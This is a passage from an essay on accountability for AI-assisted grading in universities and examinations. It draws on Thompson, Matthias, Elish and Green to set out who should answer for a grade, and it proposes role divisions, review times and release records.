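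A policy can make instructors responsible for grades without requiring them to do anything before release. A lecturer who turns on automatic release and promises to deal with any complaints has accepted responsibility but may never read most of the essays. JCQ's guidance avoids this gap by combining responsibility with a duty to review all of the work. Carnegie Mellon University's guide falls in between, since it tells staff to check and edit the AI's output but doesn't specify how thoroughly.

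A policy may also make an instructor responsible for something she can't control. If the department chose the system and its default settings, and gave her two days to return 200 marks, holding her alone responsible for the errors puts too little responsibility on the department. The law mostly leaves institutions free to decide how to divide these duties.

Internal rules can still have legal consequences. In the UK, students have a contract with their university, and the Independent Adjudicator can consider a complaint that the university ignored its own procedures. A university that tells applicants that academics mark students' work, then releases scores no academic has seen, could face such a complaint even though no statute requires academics to read the work. It could avoid the complaint by changing what it tells applicants, but it would then have to say that grades may count before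 anyone has read the essays.

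## Who should answer for a grade, and what must that person be able to do?

Suppose a history essay deserves 17 out of 20. The student put her sources in footnotes, the software dropped them when it converted the file, and the scoring system gave her 1 out of 5 for use of evidence instead of 4. The university released the resulting 14 automatically. Many university policies would make the lecturer responsible for that grade, even if the department chose the system and its settings. But "responsible" has several meanings, and the lecturer may be responsible in only some of them.

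### Cause, duty, explanation and liability

The vendor's conversion software helped cause the error. So did the decision to release scores automatically, since a lecturer who opened the original file would probably have seen the footnotes. Anyone whose job included testing the system or reading the essay had a duty to prevent the error. The person who explains the 14 to the student may have done nothing wrong, and could be a colleague covering for a lecturer on leave. Legal liability means having to answer to a court or regulator, and a university can be liable even if all its staff acted reasonably.

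| Party | How it might cause an error | Its duty to prevent errors | What it can explain | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher or marker | Approves a wrong score | Read the work and compare it with the rubric | Why this essay got this grade | Usually falls on the employer |
| Course leader | Writes a vague rubric or briefs markers badly | Check the rubric and the markers' work | The standard for the whole course | Usually falls on the employer |
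| Institution | Buys an untested system or allows too little time for review | Test the system, pay for review and provide appeals | Why it uses the system and how it corrects errors | Usually answers to the student |
| Examining body | Sends too few scripts to human markers | Monitor the marking and re-mark faulty batches | How it set the standard and, through an examiner, the mark | Answers to its regulator, where it has one |
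| Vendor | Sells faulty software or changes the model without notice | Test the product and disclose its known weaknesses | How it built and tested the system | Depends on its contract and any statutory duties |

Universities usually examine their own students, while an outside body examines pupils whose school enters them for a public exam. In either case, the vendor can't defend the score of 14 as a historian's judgement of the essay, because only someone who has read the essay can do that.

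Flores and colleagues hold both instructors and institutions responsible for grading outcomes and any harm that follows. This is fair as a general principle, but unless the university divides the duties between them, each can assume that the other has checked how the system handles essays with footnotes.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. People usually respond by looking to the official at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he looks instead at what each individual did.

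In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds people morally responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The lecturer who turned on automatic release helped to cause the 14, but she didn't know that the software dropped footnotes. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official is still responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Anyone who buys software that converts student files should expect it to lose something occasionally, so the head of department who bought it without testing it has a weaker excuse than the lecturer.

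The lecturer might add that all her colleagues use automatic release, so the student would have got the same 14 from any of them. Thompson rejects this excuse because everyone involved could use it, and then nobody would be responsible. He also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Too many people contribute to a university's unreliable marking to name them all, but only one person may be responsible for the fact that nobody tried the system on an essay with footnotes.

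A different worry is that no individual meets the tests, because nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they know about and can control. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn don't fit this division. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The owner didn't set the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings in use.

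Automated grading only partly fits this account. A language model doesn't usually keep learning while it marks essays, so a university can test the version it will use. But Matthias also discusses trained neural networks in general, which people can study only by running test cases on them. A language model is such a network, and no one at the university could have worked out beforehand that this essay would get 14.

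A named person can close the responsibility gap without being able to predict what the software will do. For Matthias, calling someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that it is right to resent or praise her for what she did. A lecturer who reads the essay and releases the grade as her own can explain her beliefs about the essay without knowing how the model arrived at its proposed grade. The student can also go to her about an error, instead of having to work out which of a dozen people let it through.

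Matthias anticipates this answer and doubts that it will help. He describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could take responsibility by checking every diagnosis, he notes, but if one were available for every case, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The objection is weaker for grading, because universities already employ people who can mark essays and mainly want to save them time. If marking an essay unaided takes ten minutes and reviewing a proposed score takes four, the software saves more than half the time. However, a department that bought the system to save all ten minutes will be tempted to name the lecturer as responsible for the grades without giving her time to review them.

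### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people in that position can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they have little control over it. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another, misleading reading, and they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had put up with a troublesome filter for weeks and designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

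Elish finds a similar pattern in aviation. Autopilots fly most of a modern flight, but American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, as they did decades ago. "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly," she writes. She accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't be held accountable, but she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's.

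A grading screen can put a lecturer in much the same position as the operators. If it shows her only the converted text, the proposed 14 and an "approve" button, she can't see that the student used footnotes. When the student complains, the university can point out that a qualified historian approved the grade.

The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. This suggests that a university is less likely to blame whoever released a bad batch of grades if it investigates before saying who was at fault.

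Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that the rules themselves can create this problem. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that staff can use their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that people can't reliably do the checking any of these policies expect. The policies then do harm by making a flawed system look safe to use, and by moving accountability from the leaders and vendors who chose its design to the staff who operate it.

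In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but he considers the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system. He also describes an Austrian employment agency that praised its algorithm's precision and, when people objected, called it only a "second opinion". A university could likewise advertise consistent AI marking to applicants and then, when a grade turns out to be wrong, stress that the lecturer made the final decision.

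Green's evidence doesn't fully apply to grading. Much of it concerns predictions that a judge can't check when deciding, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A marker can read the whole essay and mark it herself. That makes her task easier than the judge's, although the Greek teachers who corrected harsh marks only about halfway also had the evidence in front of them.

Naming a person addresses the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap, but it can also make that person a convenient target for blame. Whether this is fair to them depends on what the institution gives them along with the responsibility.

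### What a named person needs

If ignorance and compulsion, Thompson's two excuses, reduce responsibility, an institution that wants someone to answer fully for a grade must make sure that person can find out what they need to know and is free to act on it.

She needs the essay as the student submitted it, since the converted text may have lost the footnotes. She also needs the rubric and the proposed score for each criterion, with reasons she can check. A general remark such as "limited use of evidence" is of little use, but if the reason is "No sources for the claims in paragraph three", she can look at that paragraph and find the footnotes. However, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, so she should form her own view of the paragraph before reading the system's.

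Access doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. A chemist could notice that a history essay reads well and miss that it gets the causes of a war wrong. Reviewers also need to know the system's weak points, and universities can't assume they do. At Channel Islands, where Flores and her colleagues work, the union agreement makes training in AI tools voluntary for staff.

The named person must have authority to change the 14 to 17, or to withhold the grade until she is satisfied. She should not have to ask the vendor or a manager to do either. Some agencies that use risk scores require written reasons and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override the algorithm, and Green thinks researchers should evaluate this practice. In grading it could easily backfire, because a tired marker will accept a score with one click if changing it takes a paragraph of justification. Asking for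 a one-line reason in both cases would be fairer.

The person who answers for a grade also needs enough time to review it. Reviewing 300 essays takes 20 hours at four minutes each, or 1 hour 40 minutes at 20 seconds each. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 1,000 words in four minutes but only about 80 in 20 seconds, which may be less than the first paragraph. Even four minutes is too short for a long essay, and it leaves little time to think about the rubric. A department can estimate a realistic total by timing a few careful reviews of its own students' work and multiplying the average by the number of essays.

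Lack of time can act as a form of compulsion. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain makes a choice, but from options he didn't choose. If a department allows two hours for 300 essays, the lecturer can approve the grades without reviewing them or release them late. She should answer for her choice and for whether she told anyone about the problem. The department should answer for leaving her with only those options.

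If any of these conditions is missing, the lecturer can still be the first person a student contacts. But it would be unfair to hold her responsible for errors she could not have prevented with the means she had.

### A course with 300 students

The University of Minnesota makes the instructor in overall charge of a course accountable for all its grades, even when assistants do the marking. In a course with 300 students, that instructor therefore answers for hundreds of essays she hasn't read. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for how she chose and briefed the markers and for correcting errors, but harsh to blame her for every footnote a marker overlooks.

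Suppose the history course has a leader and five markers, and each marker takes 60 of the 300 essays. At four minutes per essay, each marker has four hours of work. A system proposes scores, but no grade goes out until a marker releases it. The university could divide the decisions like this.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the rubric | The course leader, after a colleague has tried it on several essays | Whether the criteria are clear and fit what the course taught |
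| Validate the system | An assessment lead from outside the course, working with two historians | Whether it scores this kind of essay well enough to use |
| Release each grade | The marker who read that essay | Whether the grade is right and what the reasons are |
| Hear an appeal | A historian who has not marked the essay | The new decision and its reasons |
| Halt release | Any marker at once; the course leader decides when to resume | Acting promptly on a suspected fault |
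| Correct a batch already released | The chair of the examination board | Finding and correcting every affected grade |

The course leader knows the essay task best, but she also wants the results out on time, so she is not the ideal person to decide whether the system is good enough. Thompson thinks people who oversee an organisation's procedures should be both independent and knowledgeable, but he recognises that these aims conflict, because the most useful knowledge tends to come from working inside the organisation. Here the assessment lead provides the independence and the two historians provide the knowledge.

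The assessment lead can't rely on the university's list of approved tools. Schneider (2026) explains in *AI-assisted Grading and Feedback* that approval typically means the institution has completed some kind of privacy assessment. That assessment is useful, but it doesn't show whether the tool marks essays well.

The University of Utah's *AI-Assisted Grading Syllabus Statement*, a template for course handouts, has the instructor carry out an "independent review" when a student questions an AI-assisted grade. In a small course there may be nobody else to do it, but the instructor has already approved the grade and may be reluctant to admit a mistake. If a course has five markers, the university can give the essay to one who hasn't seen it, and preferably not show her the earlier mark until she has given her own.

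The division of roles matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose that by Wednesday the markers have released 140 of the 300 grades. One marker notices that the system gave several essays with footnotes low scores for evidence. She corrects the ones in her pile and halts release for the whole course. The course leader confirms the fault and finds that 90 of the 300 essays have footnotes. Grades for 48 of these have not yet been released, so the markers score the evidence criterion on those essays themselves.

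The other 42 students already have their grades. According to the records, the markers changed the evidence score on 25 of these essays and left it alone on 17. A historian rereads the 17 first. She then rereads the 25, because a marker who saw a proposed 1 might have raised it only to 3 when it should have been 4. The chair of the examination board authorises the corrections and writes to all 42 students, including those whose grades stay the same, since they too may have heard about the fault.

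Everyone involved answers for something different. If the markers could see the original files, those who left the 17 scores unchanged should have noticed the footnotes. If the screen showed them only the converted text, the vendor and whoever at the university chose that screen are mainly at fault. The assessment lead has to explain why none of the test essays had footnotes. So one person can be named as responsible for each grade without taking all the blame for what went wrong.

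### What the release record should hold

The chair could find the 42 students only because the university had recorded each release. Under this arrangement, the entry for the student whose essay deserved 17 might look like this.

| Entry | Example | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The marker's name | The student and the university know whom to ask |
| AI score | 5, 4, 1 and 4, total 14 | Shows what the marker was given |
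| Final grade | 17 | Shows what the university issued |
| Changes | Evidence raised from 1 to 4, "sources are in the footnotes" | Gives the reason and may reveal a wider fault |
| System version | The versions of the model, prompt, rubric and file converter | Identifies other essays scored in the same way |
| Time | Scored Monday 21:10, opened Tuesday 10:02, released Tuesday 10:07 | Shows whether anyone opened the essay before release |

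The software should save the proposed score before the marker can edit it. When someone corrects a released grade, the correction should be a new entry beside the old one. Otherwise, the university may lose track of which grade the student used in applications made before the correction.

A log of how long each essay was open can show that a review was too short, but not that it was good. An essay that was open for 20 seconds can't have had a proper review, but one that was open for 40 minutes may have been left on the screen while the marker was away.

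A record like this could also make it easy to blame the marker, who is the most junior person involved. Three hundred approvals at 20 seconds each look like negligence if the record omits that the department allowed 1 hour 40 minutes for the job. The university should therefore also record how much time it allotted, who decided on that amount and who chose the release setting, so that there is evidence about the people who planned the marker's work too.

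### What students should know

Before students submit their work, they need to know whether an AI system will propose a score, what a person will do with that score and how to question the result. When they receive the grade, they need the reasons for it, the name of someone who can discuss it and the deadline for an appeal.

Utah's template states that the instructor reviews every AI suggestion before grades become final. Students can ask for a fully human review, and asking won't count against them. They can also ask for marking without AI on particular assignments, such as personal narratives, and don't have to give a reason.

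Schneider goes further and wants instructors to get students' consent before uploading their work. She writes about Canada, where students normally own the copyright in their assignments, and points out that removing a student's name doesn't give anyone permission to copy the essay into another company's system. Students who refuse should have their work marked by a person, with no penalty.

A department that lets students opt out of AI marking has to set aside time for it. If 30 of the 300 students opt out, and marking an essay without AI takes ten minutes, their essays take five hours to mark instead of two. Without the extra three hours, markers would have to rush those students' work.

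Telling students that AI wrote their feedback may reduce their effort. The University of Minnesota cites a 2026 study by Morris and Maes in which people who believed a person had written their feedback spent more time on later assignments than those who believed AI had written it, although the feedback was identical. A department would do better to have the marker, who has read the essay anyway, add a sentence of her own than to be vague about where its comments come from.

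### One class and a state examination

In a class of 30, the teacher can take on most of these roles. She writes the rubric, reads the work, releases the grades and deals with the first complaints. Reviewing 30 short essays at four minutes each takes two hours. Somebody else, perhaps the head of department, should decide whether the system is fit to use and hear appeals when she rejects a complaint. Two teachers could test the system by marking last year's essays before looking at its scores. A test on one class won't reveal a rare fault, so schools that use the same product should tell one another about the errors they find.

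The teacher must also be able to stop the automatic release of grades herself. If only a district administrator can change that setting, she lacks the authority she needs to answer for the grades, however well she knows her pupils.

A state examination is too large for this arrangement. Reading the 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts case at four minutes each would take 50,000 hours, or 25 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. An examining body that uses human markers can still name a person responsible for each script, because each marker answers for the scripts she marked. A chief examiner approves the rubric and answers for the common standard. An official with power over the whole operation decides when to release the results, and can halt the release or order a re-mark. Examiners who didn't originally mark the script hear appeals.

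If software alone marks most scripts, the chief examiner, the official and the appeal examiners keep their roles, but nobody answers for an individual grade unless a student asks. England's rules don't currently allow software to be the sole marker, and Williamson treats the amount of human involvement needed for accountability as an open question for the regulator.

### Can an official answer for the procedure?

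The alternative to naming a person for each script is to name an official who answers for how the examining body produces all its grades. Thompson offers the best support for this. He accepts that after a large failure it may be impossible to divide all the blame among individuals, because the harm exceeds what any of them did. He therefore proposes "prospective design responsibility", under which an organisation appoints people to monitor its procedures and correct defects in them. If those people neglect the job, it will be clear that they are to blame for the next failure, even if many others contributed to it.

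This suits automated scoring because the official can know the system's error rate, decide how many scripts go to people and stop the release, so she has real control over what she answers for. An examiner who reads one script at a time may never notice a fault that affects 1,400 of them. Blame also falls on someone with power over the design, as Elish and Green want. Green's own remedy, which is broadly similar, would make a public agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and obtain public approval before using it. An examining body that claimed its reviewers would catch wrong scores would first have to test whether they do.

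The main argument against relying on the official is that she can tell a student how often the system is right, but not why his essay got 14. The same argument applied to a school that judges in advance. Matthias considers this kind of answer in a footnote about his lifts. Even if 97% of them run within 1% of their best performance, errors can still happen, and he thinks the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible for one. The student may also have suffered from an error that the official knowingly accepted. If she approved a system that gets one essay in 500 wrong, and his is the one, the procedure worked as planned and she has nothing to apologise for.

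The official could also become a figurehead. Thompson complains of people who "take responsibility" for a failure without facing any consequences, and an official who signs off 750,000 results could easily do the same. Or she might become a crumple zone herself, if a minister fixed the budget and the results date and left her to sign. She needs the same conditions as a marker, adapted to her job: access to the test results, enough expertise to understand them, the power to delay the release of grades, and the time to use that power.

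Chief examiners already answer for procedures, since they can't read every script either, and a defender could cite this as a precedent. But in an exam with human markers, somebody else has read each script and can be asked about it. The official there is responsible in addition to the markers, while under fully automatic scoring she would be the only person responsible.

She can properly answer for whether the examining body should have used the system and whether it corrected the faults it found. To answer for individual grades as well, she would have to guarantee that a competent examiner will read any script on request and give reasons before the student loses a place over the result. This is feasible. If students query 2% of 750,000 essays, examiners have 15,000 to read. At ten minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, or 50 hours for each of 50 examiners.

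The guarantee still leaves out the 98% who don't ask. That seems acceptable for a weekly quiz, because the teacher will soon have other evidence of what a pupil can do. It is much harder to accept for an exam that decides who goes to university, because a student may get only one result.
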